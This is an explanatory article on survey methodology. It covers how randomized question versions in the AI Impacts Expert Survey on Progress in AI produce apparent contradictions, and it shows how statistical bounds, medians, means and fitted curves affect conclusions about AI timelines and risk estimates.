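# Between-respondent and within-respondent incoherence in randomized surveys of AI researchers

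## How surveys of AI researchers divide questions among respondents

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of people who publish at leading artificial intelligence venues, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It covers when machines will reach particular abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be. On many topics, AI Impacts writes several versions of a question and randomly assigns each respondent one of them. As a result, the published answers sometimes seem to contradict each other.

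In the 2022 edition, for example, some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Their median answer was 5%. Other respondents gave the probability that the same catastrophe will result from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. AI Impacts acknowledged the mismatch in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), noting that different random subsets of respondents had answered the two questions, so logic did not require the medians to agree. The groups were also small, with 149 people answering the broad question and 162 the narrow one, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,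 Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

Three different things can look like a contradiction in a table of results.

A researcher who puts 5% on the broad event and 10% on the narrow one has given incoherent answers, meaning answers that break a rule of probability or logic. Detecting this takes a within-respondent comparison, which compares two or more answers from the same person. Nobody in the 2022 survey could contradict themselves in this way, because nobody received both questions.

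Two groups can also give inconsistent figures. The 5% and the 10% can only be compared between respondents, since each figure comes from people who saw only one version of the question. Perhaps many of those who answered the narrow question would also have put 10% or more on the broad one, but the survey did not ask them.

Finally, medians can fail to add up to 100% even when each respondent's answers do. In the same 2022 survey, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the five medians added up to 60%.

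### The rules that coherent answers obey

Four rules cover nearly all the cases in these surveys. Below, P(A) is the probability a person gives to event A.

- A special case is never likelier than the general case. If B can happen only when A happens, then P(B) ≤ P(A). Someone who puts 5% on extinction from AI cannot coherently put 10% on extinction from AI that humans failed to control.
- Equivalent questions get equal answers. If A and B are the same event under two descriptions, then P(A) = P(B). Someone who puts 50% on a milestone within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the question of how long it will take until the chance reaches 50%.
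- Outcomes that exclude each other and together cover every possibility sum to 100%. Someone who puts 50% on a good outcome and 30% on a neutral one has exactly 20% left for a bad one.
- The chance that something happens by a later date is never lower than the chance that it happens by an earlier date. Someone who puts 40% on a milestone within ten years cannot put 30% on the same milestone within twenty.

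The rule about dates follows from the rule about special cases, because arriving within ten years is a special case of arriving within twenty. A person can obey all four rules and still be badly wrong about the future, since the rules only require the answers to be consistent with one another.

Most of the rules can usually be applied to a survey just by reading its questions. Equivalence also requires judging whether two wordings describe the same event, and respondents may not read them as the survey's designers did. This judgment is open to dispute for one pair of questions in ESPAI, one on tasks and the other on occupations.

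### Who receives the survey

AI Impacts has run ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. The 2016 and 2022 editions went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts randomly split its list of authors in half with another survey team. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people and received 738 responses (17%).

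For 2023 the team added four venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and dropped the split. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, or 92% of the names it had collected. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459. The team received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question. It had first run a pilot, offering $50 to about 1,000 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

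With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia at 84%. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid drawing in people with a special concern about risk. Who takes part affects how well ESPAI represents the field, but it matters much less for comparing two versions of a question, because the versions are randomly assigned among people who have already chosen to take part.

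Comparisons between randomly assigned versions of a question could be biased if people skip the question after seeing their version. This was rare in 2023, when on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped ordinary question had answers from 90%. People who leave the survey before reaching a random split cannot bias the comparison, since they have not seen either version. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the questionnaire, compared with 73% (536 of 738) in 2022.

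As of mid-2026, the 2023 edition appears to be the latest with published results. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, announced in the *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog had no post with those results in January 2026, and the announcement was unchanged in June. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), written early that year, also treats the 2023 edition as the most recent large expert survey. Little is public about the 2024 design except that it was very similar to the 2023 one and added a link where people who declined could say why. Only a handful used the link.

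### The two milestones and the two question formats

Much of the apparent incoherence in ESPAI concerns when machines will match people in all areas. The survey defines that point in two ways.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can outdo people at every task and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concern whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone uses them.

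In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue that the two milestones should lie close together. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI seems to have reached FAOL already or to be near it. They concede that respondents may see a looser connection, and the two questions appear in different contexts. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Just before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will become automatable, and name an occupation that they expect to be among the last.

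Cutting across the choice of milestone is a choice of format. In a fixed-probabilities question, the respondent gives the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. In a fixed-years question, the years are given and the respondent supplies the probabilities, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years. The discrepancy entered an earlier edition by mistake, and the team kept it so that the editions would stay comparable.)

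For a perfectly coherent person, the two formats are interchangeable. Suppose a researcher believes that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20. The researcher would answer 10% and 50% when given those years in the fixed-years format, and 10 and 20 years when given those probabilities in the fixed-probabilities format. Each format takes three points from the same rising curve of probability over time, and the only difference is whether the survey sets the years or the probabilities.

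The curve is also how the team combines answers. For each respondent *i* it fits a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to the three points. This yields a function *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that the milestone has arrived *t* years from now. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of these functions over all *n* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

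In a headline forecast such as the 2023 survey's "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047", the year is the point at which this averaged curve crosses one half. The curve combines answers to both question formats, which were shown to different people. Before fitting any curves, the team also removes certain answers, including those that give a lower probability for a later year. These answers break the rule about dates, so the aggregate forecast excludes one kind of individual incoherence.

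### The path through the 2023 questionnaire

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has far more questions than one person could reasonably answer. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes per person, AI Impacts sends most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents. Grace and colleagues chose the sample size for each question based on the question's importance and how much a larger sample would add.

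The 2023 survey took each respondent through a series of stages, and at most of them it randomly assigned one question, or one block of questions, from several. For example, a respondent might get the fixed-years format at the start and estimate the date of HLMI, while a colleague estimates the date of FAOL. She then gets four of the 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine learning paper. Like everyone else, she divides 100% among the five long-run effects of HLMI. Near the end she gets one of three wordings of the extinction question, and the survey ends with questions about her background.

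Even the order varied. Half of the respondents answered questions about nearer-term harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question had mentioned extinction.

The number of usable answers shows how unevenly the questions were spread.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Share of the 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI, five outcomes | 2,704 | 97% |
| Date of HLMI | 1,714 | 62% |
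| Concern about 11 AI-related scenarios | 1,345 | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 1,321 | 48% |
| Whether users in 2028 can know an AI system's true reasons | 912 | 33% |
| Date of FAOL | 774 | 28% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | 661 | 24% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 24% |
| Whether a stated argument for an intelligence explosion is correct | 299 | 11% |
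| Date of any one of the 39 tasks | about 250 | 9% |

The three wordings of the extinction question together drew 2,637 answers, or 95% of the sample of 2,778. Some readers have wrongly inferred from the 655 answers to one wording that the other three quarters of the sample declined to discuss extinction, although nearly all of those respondents answered one of the other two wordings.

The three wordings also let the team check whether small changes in wording affect the answers. AI Impacts also uses them to argue that if one group gives at least a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years, and another gives at least a 5% chance of extinction through loss of control, then the respondents as a whole must give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI in general. This argument relies on the rule that an outcome is at least as likely as any special case of it. It is sound if the people in each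 group would have applied that rule to the general question, which they were not asked.

Most of the random draws are independent of each other. For example, a respondent who drew the FAOL question was as likely as anyone else to draw the 100-year wording of the extinction question. The main exception is the format. Respondents were randomly assigned, in equal proportions, to fixed years or fixed probabilities, and each person kept the same format for every question about dates, because switching would have confused people. The allocation of some optional write-in questions is also linked from one question to the next. In the 2022 edition, people who had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI, or in a similar 2019 survey led by Baobao Zhang, received the questions they had answered before instead of a fresh draw, so that the team could follow the same individuals over time.

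This layout determines which pairs of answers can come from one person. No respondent in 2023 gave dates in both formats, dated both HLMI and FAOL, or answered two wordings of the extinction question, so any contradiction between those answers is between groups. Nearly every respondent gave three linked points for each milestone they dated, five probabilities for the long-run effects of HLMI, and an answer to one wording of the extinction question, which can be compared with those five probabilities. Other combinations occur by chance. Because the draws are independent, about 15% of the sample, or some 400 people, should have both dated HLMI and given a probability of extinction within 100 years.

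## What randomly assigned groups can show about individual answers

Nobody in the 2022 survey answered both extinction questions, but each respondent presumably has a potential answer to both, meaning the answer she would give if asked. Let A be the probability she would give to the general event, extinction from AI, and let B be the probability she would give to the special case, extinction because humans could not control AI. (In the rules above, these letters stood for events, not answers.) Anyone whose B is above her A is incoherent. The survey team can't count these people because it has only one of the two numbers for each respondent.

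The fundamental problem of causal inference, as Holland (1986) called it in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, is that nobody can observe how the same person responds both with a treatment and without it. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program, no one can see the score she would have got that year on the standard program. In a survey experiment, the treatment is the wording of the question.

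Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same. A person who flicks a light switch on and off to learn what it does assumes that the room has not changed in the meantime and that the first flick did not alter the result of the second. Asking one person both survey questions relies on the same two assumptions, but they are less safe for people than for light switches because one question can influence the answer to the next. The other way, which ESPAI uses for its extinction questions, is to estimate averages over a population rather than effects on individuals, using some people to learn about A and others to learn about B.

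### What random assignment recovers

Suppose 1,000 researchers take part, and each has a card with her answer A on the front and her answer B on the back. The survey team reads only the fronts of 500 cards drawn at random and only the backs of the other 500.

A random draw doesn't depend on the numbers on the cards. If 30% of all 1,000 fronts show a probability of 20% or more, then about 30% of the 500 fronts that the team reads will too. The same is true for any other threshold, so the team can estimate the whole distribution of A, apart from chance variation. It can estimate the distribution of B from the other 500 cards in the same way. Holland points out that this can fail when the groups aren't assigned at random. If respondents could choose their question, for instance, people worried about losing control of AI might pick the one about control, and their answers would not represent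 everyone's.

Random assignment also lets the team estimate the average difference between how researchers would answer A and B, even though each researcher answers only one. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages. So if the B group averages 15% and the A group averages 12.5%, researchers would answer about 2.5 percentage points higher on B than on A, on average.

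When a survey randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of a question, it can estimate the distribution of answers to each version, but it cannot show which answers would come from the same person. Pairing the answers differently would leave both distributions and their averages unchanged, but it could greatly change the number of people who would give a higher answer to the second version. Fan and Park (2006), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, make the general point that random assignment identifies the distribution of each potential outcome, but the two samples contain no information about how the outcomes depend on each other. A bigger survey would not help, because it would only measure the two distributions more precisely.

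Government statisticians have the same difficulty when they combine surveys. An economist might want to know how income and spending are related when one survey asked some households about income and another asked different households about spending. Conti, Marella and Scanu, in *Uncertainty Analysis in Statistical Matching*, define statistical matching as estimating the joint distribution of two variables that no survey observes together. Statisticians have traditionally assumed that the two variables are unrelated among households that look alike on the characteristics both surveys record. Conti and colleagues consider this assumption usually wrong. D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu (2006), in *Statistical Matching for Categorical Data*, instead work out every joint distribution that could have produced both samples.

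### Bounds on the share of incoherent people

The two separate distributions limit how the answers can pair up. If 70% of people own a car and 50% own a bicycle, then at least 20% own both, because the shares add to 120%. At most 50% own both, because only 50% own a bicycle. In general, if a share *u* of a population has one property and a share *v* has another, the share with both is at least *u* + *v* − 1 and at most the smaller of *u* and *v*. These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

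They lead to a lower bound on the share of incoherent people. Pick any percentage *t*. A person whose B is at least *t* and whose A is below *t* must have B above A. The share of people with B at least *t* is P(B ≥ *t*), and the share with A below *t* is 1 − P(A ≥ *t*). The share with both properties is therefore at least P(B ≥ *t*) − P(A ≥ *t*). Since this is true for every *t*, the strongest conclusion comes from the *t* with the largest gap:

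share with B above A ≥ the largest value, over all *t*, of P(B ≥ *t*) − P(A ≥ *t*)

For example, if 60% of the B group put the special case at 10% or more, and only 45% of the A group put the general event that high, then at least 15% of people are incoherent.

For the upper bound, pick any *t* again. If a person's B is above her A, then either her B is above *t* or her A is below *t*. Otherwise her B would be at most *t* and her A at least *t*, which is coherent. Every incoherent person therefore belongs to at least one of these two sets, and the share of incoherent people cannot exceed the two shares added together:

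share with B above A ≤ the smallest value, over all *t*, of P(B > *t*) + P(A < *t*), or 100% if that is smaller

Both bounds use only the separate distributions of answers, which random assignment lets a survey estimate. The same reasoning applies to forecast dates, where the answers are years instead of percentages.

Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *Treatment effects on ordinal outcomes*, derived equivalent formulas for bounds on the share of people who benefit from a treatment when the outcome is an ordered category, such as a level of education. They also proved that these bounds can't be tightened without further information, by constructing for each bound a pairing of treated and untreated outcomes that fits both groups' distributions and reaches the bound exactly.

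The mathematics began with Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked how much the separate distributions of two random quantities constrain the distribution of their sum. G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf solved the problem independently in papers of 1982. Their answer also covers differences, since B − A is the sum of B and −A. A person is incoherent when that difference is positive. Fan and Park applied the results to treatment effects in randomized experiments.

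Fan and Park wrote their formula for continuous outcomes, where two answers are practically never equal. But survey respondents favor round numbers, and many answer exactly 5%, 10% or 20%. Zhang and Richardson's *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) showed that the formula is looser than necessary for such answers. In one of their examples, 50% of people would have the highest of three outcomes without a treatment, and 70% would have the lowest outcome with it. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people must fall from the highest outcome to the lowest, but the continuous formula gives a lower bound of zero. The bounds above allow for ties.

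### When the groups prove incoherence

Suppose half of group A answer 5% and half answer 20%, while half of group B answer 10% and half answer 20%. The shares change only at the answers people give, so checking *t* at 5%, 10% and 20% is enough.

| *t* | Lower bound: P(B ≥ *t*) − P(A ≥ *t*) | Upper bound: P(B > *t*) + P(A < *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% − 100% = 0% | 100% + 0% = 100% |
| 10% | 100% − 50% = 50% | 50% + 50% = 100% |
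| 20% | 50% − 50% = 0% | 0% + 50% = 50% |

The largest lower bound is 50% and the smallest upper bound is also 50%, so exactly half the people are incoherent. The reason is easy to see. Anyone who would give 5% to the general event would give at least 10% to the special case, since nobody gives it less. Anyone who would give 20% to the general event would give the special case 20% at most. (The continuous formula has an upper bound of 100% here, because it makes no allowance for people who would answer 20% to both questions.)

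Comparing averages would have shown much less. The average is 12.5% for A and 15% for B, so at least one person must have B above A. But one person's two answers can differ by as much as 100 points, so the 2.5-point difference in averages only proves that at least 2.5% of people are incoherent.

Even in this example, the survey doesn't show how badly people contradict themselves. Everyone who would say 5% to the general question might say 10% to the special case, a contradiction of 5 points. Or they might all say 20%, a contradiction of 15 points, while the people who would say 20% to the general question would say 10% to the special case. The group results would be the same either way.

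The two bounds rarely meet. Suppose instead that answers to the general question split evenly between 5%, 10% and 20%, and answers to the special case between 10%, 20% and 30%. Everyone might be incoherent, if the people who would answer 5%, 10% and 20% to the general question would answer 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively, to the special case. Or two thirds of people might give the same answer to both questions, while the other third would go from 5% to 30%. The bounds are therefore one third and 100%, and the group answers can't show whether a third of people contradict themselves badly or everyone does so mildly.

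### When the groups agree

Now suppose that both groups split evenly between 5% and 20%. The distributions are identical, so every group statistic, including the average, is the same. At *t* = 5% and *t* = 20%, the gap for the lower bound is zero, and the sum for the upper bound is 50%. So anywhere from none to half of the people may be incoherent.

| How the answers pair up | Would answer 5% to A | Would answer 20% to A | Share with B above A |
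|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same answer twice | all give 5% to B | all give 20% to B | 0% |
| The two answers are unrelated | half give 5% and half 20% to B | half give 5% and half 20% to B | 25% |
| Everyone switches | all give 20% to B | all give 5% to B | 50% |

Two randomly assigned groups can give matching answers even if many individuals would contradict themselves. Suppose one group estimates the probability of extinction from AI, the other estimates the probability of extinction from loss of control over AI, and in each group half answer 5% and half answer 20%. It is possible that everyone would have given the other number if asked the other question. Half the people would then put 5% on extinction from AI and 20% on extinction from loss of control over AI, which is a contradiction because the first includes the second. The other half would move from 20% to 5%, which is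 coherent, and the two changes would cancel out in the totals.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same arithmetic in tests of website designs. If half the users shown the old version of a page click, and half the users shown the new version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned half the users into clickers and the other half into non-clickers. Kallus proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, even unlimited data would not determine the share of people harmed unless people who look alike on the recorded characteristics all have the same outcome under one of the versions.

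The lower bound is zero whenever, at every threshold, the A group has at least as many people at or above that threshold as the B group. Everyone could then be coherent, because matching the highest A with the highest B, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, leaves nobody with a B above their A. If the condition fails at even one threshold, some people must be incoherent. Lu and colleagues trace this result to work by Volker Strassen in 1965.

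Matching distributions across the two groups are even weaker evidence of individual coherence when the two questions are equivalent, because any difference between a person's two answers is then incoherent. If half of each group answers 5% and half answers 20%, the share of people who would answer incoherently could be anywhere from zero, if everyone would give the same answer to both questions, to 100%, if everyone would switch.

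### How little medians reveal

The bounds need the full distribution of answers. Survey reports usually feature medians, which give much less information. Suppose that out of 101 people, 51 would give the general event 5% and 50 would give it 10%, while 50 would give the special case 5% and 51 would give it 10%. The medians are 5% and 10%, like those in the 2022 survey, but perhaps only one person is incoherent, moving from 5% to 10% while everyone else gives the same answer twice. If all 101 people would answer 5% and then 10%, the medians would be the same, but everyone would be incoherent.

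Medians of 5% for the general event and 10% for the special case are compatible with almost any amount of individual incoherence. If these are the true medians of the answers everyone would give to both questions, they show only that at least one person would answer incoherently.

### Narrowing the range

An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming something about how answers pair up, though comparing the groups can rarely confirm the assumption. For instance, assuming that A and B are unrelated makes 25% of people incoherent in the example where the groups agree. Under that assumption, a researcher who puts 20% on extinction in general is no more likely than anyone else to put 20% on extinction through loss of control. That is hard to believe, since someone pessimistic about one is probably pessimistic about the other. Lu and colleagues suggest using the unrelated case as a limit when a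 negative relationship is unlikely, which would lower the maximum in this example from 50% to 25%.

Another option is to assume that the wording shifts everyone's answer by the same amount, so the average difference applies to each individual. Holland notes that data can partly test this assumption. It fails in the example where the answers are 5% and 20% in group A and 10% and 20% in group B, because a shift that moves 5% to 10% would also move 20% to 25%, and nobody in group B answers 25%.

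D'Orazio and colleagues use logical constraints to discard impossible combinations, such as a person who is both ten years old and married. Incoherent answers cannot be discarded in the same way, because people do give them. If both groups split evenly between 5% and 20%, discarding incoherent pairs would leave only one way to match the answers, with everyone giving the same answer twice. But this would assume that respondents are coherent, which is the question under investigation.

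Background information about respondents is a safer way to narrow the range. Suppose the groups again split evenly between 5% and 20%. If everyone in industry says 5% and every academic says 20% in both groups, then each person would give the same answer to either question, and nobody is incoherent. If industry researchers instead say 5% to the general question and 20% to the special case, and academics do the reverse, half of the respondents are incoherent. The overall results are identical in the two cases, but breaking them down by workplace distinguishes them.

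Real characteristics predict answers much less well, so the gain is usually smaller. In an example from Lu and colleagues, computing the bounds separately for two halves of a population narrows a range of 50–100% to 50–90%. For ESPAI, respondents' earlier answers might be more useful than their workplaces. An analyst could compare answers to the different extinction wordings among people who had given similar probabilities to an extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI.

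### What the bounds assume

The calculations so far treat the group percentages as exact, but chance can put more pessimists in one group than the other, which matters when groups are small. The 2022 extinction questions had groups of 149 and 162 people. If about half of each group is above some threshold, the gap between the two shares has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The estimated lower bound also tends to be too high, because it is the largest gap over all thresholds, and some gaps will be large by luck. If two groups of that size had identical true distributions, the largest gap in the direction of incoherence would still average about 7 percentage points, or somewhat less if answers cluster on round numbers. An analyst who took that gap at face value would conclude that at least 7% of people must be incoherent, when the true lower bound is zero. Lu and colleagues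 measured this kind of bias by simulating experiments on the share of people for whom a treatment is at least as good as no treatment. Their estimated lower bound was too high by 1.7 to 3.7 points with 100 participants, and by 0.7 to 1.6 points with 500. A correction based on repeatedly resampling the data removed more than 60% of the bias in most cases.

People who skip a question after seeing it also weaken the lower bound. The average skipping rate in 2023 was about 4%. At that rate, a lower bound of 50% could fall to 44% in the worst case, where everyone who skipped in group A would have answered above the threshold and everyone who skipped in group B would have answered below it. If 10% of each group skipped, the worst case would be 35%.

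The bounds also assume that a respondent's answer does not depend on which version her colleagues received. Respondents who discussed the survey before answering could violate this assumption, but this is probably a minor concern for a 15-minute online questionnaire.

The potential answers A and B are the ones a person would give to each question without seeing the other. They may differ from what she would say if she saw both. For example, a researcher might say 5% to the general question alone and 10% to the special case alone, but notice the conflict and change one answer if she saw them together. The bounds still count her as incoherent, because they concern her separate answers.

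Incoherence in this sense also doesn't have to be a settled belief. Many people have probably never put a number on the chance of extinction from AI before a survey asks them to, and their answer may depend on their mood or what they have just read. Someone whose answers vary this way could have B above A on the day of the survey and A above B a week later.

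## How coherent individuals can produce incoherent group figures

Some contradictions in published results can arise even when every respondent is coherent, because analysts reduce many answers to one figure. The clearest case in ESPAI is the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, where each person's answers total 100% but the medians do not. AI Impacts published both the medians and the means for 2022, and the post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives both for 2023.

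| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Total | 60% | 99% | 75% | 100% |

Subtracting the first four 2022 medians from 100% would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 45%, but the median answer was 5%. The 2022 means add up to 99% because of rounding, which can shift the total of five figures by up to 2.5 points when each is rounded to a whole number.

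Each respondent's five answers total 100%. The five means must also total 100%, apart from rounding, because adding the means gives the same result as averaging the respondents' totals. Medians can total less or more than 100%. Suppose three researchers divide 100% among a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. If their answers are 80/10/10, 10/80/10 and 10/10/80, the median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians total 30%. If their answers are 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50, every median is 50% and the medians total 150%.

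In 2022 the medians totaled less than 100% because the answers were lopsided. For the extremely bad outcome, 25% of respondents answered 0%, while 48% answered 10% or more. The high answers raise the mean a lot, but the median would be the same whether everyone above it had said 6% or 90%. Every mean that year was higher than its median, and the means total 100%, so the medians had to total less.

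The same problem affects sums of only some of the outcomes. The median probability of any bad outcome in 2023 was not necessarily 15% + 5% = 20%. To find it, an analyst would have to add each person's two answers and then take the median of the totals. The problem does not arise with only two possible outcomes, because each person's second probability is 100% minus the first, so the two medians also add up to 100%.

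### Why the order of medians still matters

Medians preserve order, although they do not preserve sums. If everyone in a group rates B no higher than A, the median of B is no higher than the median of A, and the same is true of the means.

Because no person's B exceeds their A, the total of the Bs cannot exceed the total of the As. Dividing both by the number of people preserves their order, so the mean B cannot exceed the mean A.

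Medians and other percentiles obey the rule too. Each person's B is no higher than their A, so the *k* people with the lowest A values all have a B no higher than the *k*-th lowest A. The *k*-th lowest B is therefore no higher than the *k*-th lowest A. This holds for every *k*, so it holds for the median, which is the middle value or the average of the two middle values, and for every other percentile.

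If every researcher rated a special case no higher than the general case, the median for the special case would be no higher either. So the fact that medians do not add up cannot explain the 2022 extinction answers, where the special case had the higher median. That leaves two possible explanations, both of which AI Impacts mentioned. Chance may have put more worried people in the group that answered the narrower question. Or some researchers would rate the special case higher, perhaps because a specific story about losing control is easier to picture than extinction in general.

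The rule about dates holds for the median of coherent answers for the same reason. If the median probability in one group of respondents fell as the deadline moved later, at least one person in the group must have answered incoherently.

### Averaging years and averaging probabilities

Equivalent questions should produce equal medians and means if both groups answer in the same units. But respondents give years in one date format and probabilities in the other, so taking the mean can create a contradiction.

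Suppose two of three researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive in 10 years, and the third is certain that it will take 1,000. If a survey asks them how many years it will take, the mean answer is 340. If it asks for the probability that HLMI arrives within 50 years, they answer 100%, 100% and 0%, and the mean is 67%. The first mean suggests that HLMI is centuries away and the second that it is likely within 50 years, though both come from the same three coherent people. The medians, 10 years and 100%, are consistent.

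Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 responses on AI Impacts' website, suspected that medians always agree in this way but had not worked out a proof. The argument is short. A researcher gives HLMI at least a 50% chance by some year exactly when the date at which she reaches 50% is that year or earlier. The same people are therefore on the early side whichever format the survey uses, and if they are a majority, both medians are on the early side too. The argument works for any other probability as well. (A group with an even number of people can produce a small mismatch, because the median is then the average of two middle answers.)

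A few extreme answers can greatly inflate a mean of years. In 2023, respondents were asked how many years it would take until HLMI had a 90% chance of having arrived. The median answer was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000. Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years whenever someone answered "never" or "infinity". With 875 people answering the HLMI question in this format, four such entries are enough to produce that mean.

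For this reason the survey team averages probabilities rather than years. The number used to represent "never" then makes almost no difference, because the probability for the next few centuries is about zero whichever number is used.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

The gamma curve that the team fits to each person's three answers has two adjustable numbers. One controls the shape of the curve and the other stretches it along the time axis. The team's software looks for the pair of numbers that makes this sum as small as possible:

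(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the respondent's three probabilities, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the heights of the curve at the same three dates.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so fitting it to any two of the three points determines the third. If it gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20, it has to reach 90% after about 35 years. That curve fits a researcher who answers 10, 20 and 35 years almost perfectly, but no gamma curve matches the beliefs of one who answers 10, 20 and 150.

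Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve usually passes close to two of the answers and misses the 10% or the 90% point badly. In one example, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. The fitting formula penalizes this miss of about 10 points no more than a miss from 50% to 60%, but the curve cuts the chance that the event comes later, or never, from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. By his informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, similarly warned in a 2023 table of timeline forecasts that values taken from a fitted gamma curve would misrepresent respondents' beliefs in some important ways.

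Adamczewski tried to fix this in two ways. He used a different formula, the log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and he used a family of flexible curves he had developed, which pass through all three points exactly. Neither changed the aggregate forecast much. He says he does not fully understand why, but notes that most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. It probably also helps that the worst errors are at the ends of the curves. Moving one person from 90% to 99.98% changes an average over hundreds of people very little, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

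An analyst interested in one question in one format can read the answers directly, without the curves. The curves are needed to combine the two formats. They are also needed to compare editions of the survey, because "within 20 years" ends in 2042 for someone answering in 2022 and in 2043 for someone answering a year later.

### Combining the curves

How the analyst combines the curves matters much more than how well each curve fits. Adamczewski took the median of respondents' probabilities at each year instead of the mean. For all six milestones he compared, the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it.

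For the early years, most people give low probabilities, and the few who give high ones pull up the mean. Among respondents who saw the fixed-years format, the mean probability of FAOL within 20 years was 12%, while the median was 2%. For distant years, most people are nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived, and the remaining doubters pull the mean down. The median curve is therefore steeper than the mean curve, which makes the group look more confident. Both curves cross 50% in about the same year.

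Neither the mean nor the median describes a divided group well. Respondents' probabilities of FAOL by 2080 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, at a probability that few respondents hold. The median falls inside one cluster and can move a long way when a few people change sides. Adamczewski rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because it gives the same result whether he combines years or probabilities.

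Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which many forecasting researchers recommend and which gives more weight to extreme predictions. If one forecaster says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, and many ESPAI respondents answer 0% or 100%. An analyst can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, and then the result depends heavily on the cutoff. With cutoffs at 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly reproduces the survey team's curves. Adamczewski thinks those cutoffs are too severe, since the survey itself asks people when a milestone will reach 10% and 90% probability.

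### The dispute over combining questions

Adamczewski's most contentious choice was to combine HLMI and FAOL into one forecast. He pooled the answers to both questions and resampled the FAOL answers, which were fewer, so that each milestone had equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
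| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(These are Adamczewski's calculations. Grace and colleagues put the 50% year for FAOL at 2116.)

The combined forecast reaches 80% before either of the separate ones because it uses the median instead of the mean. The mean of a pool with equal numbers of HLMI and FAOL answers always lies between the two separate means, so it would reach 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843. The median can reach 80% even if many respondents still give much lower probabilities. Combining the questions and switching to the median are separate decisions, and a reader could accept one without the other.

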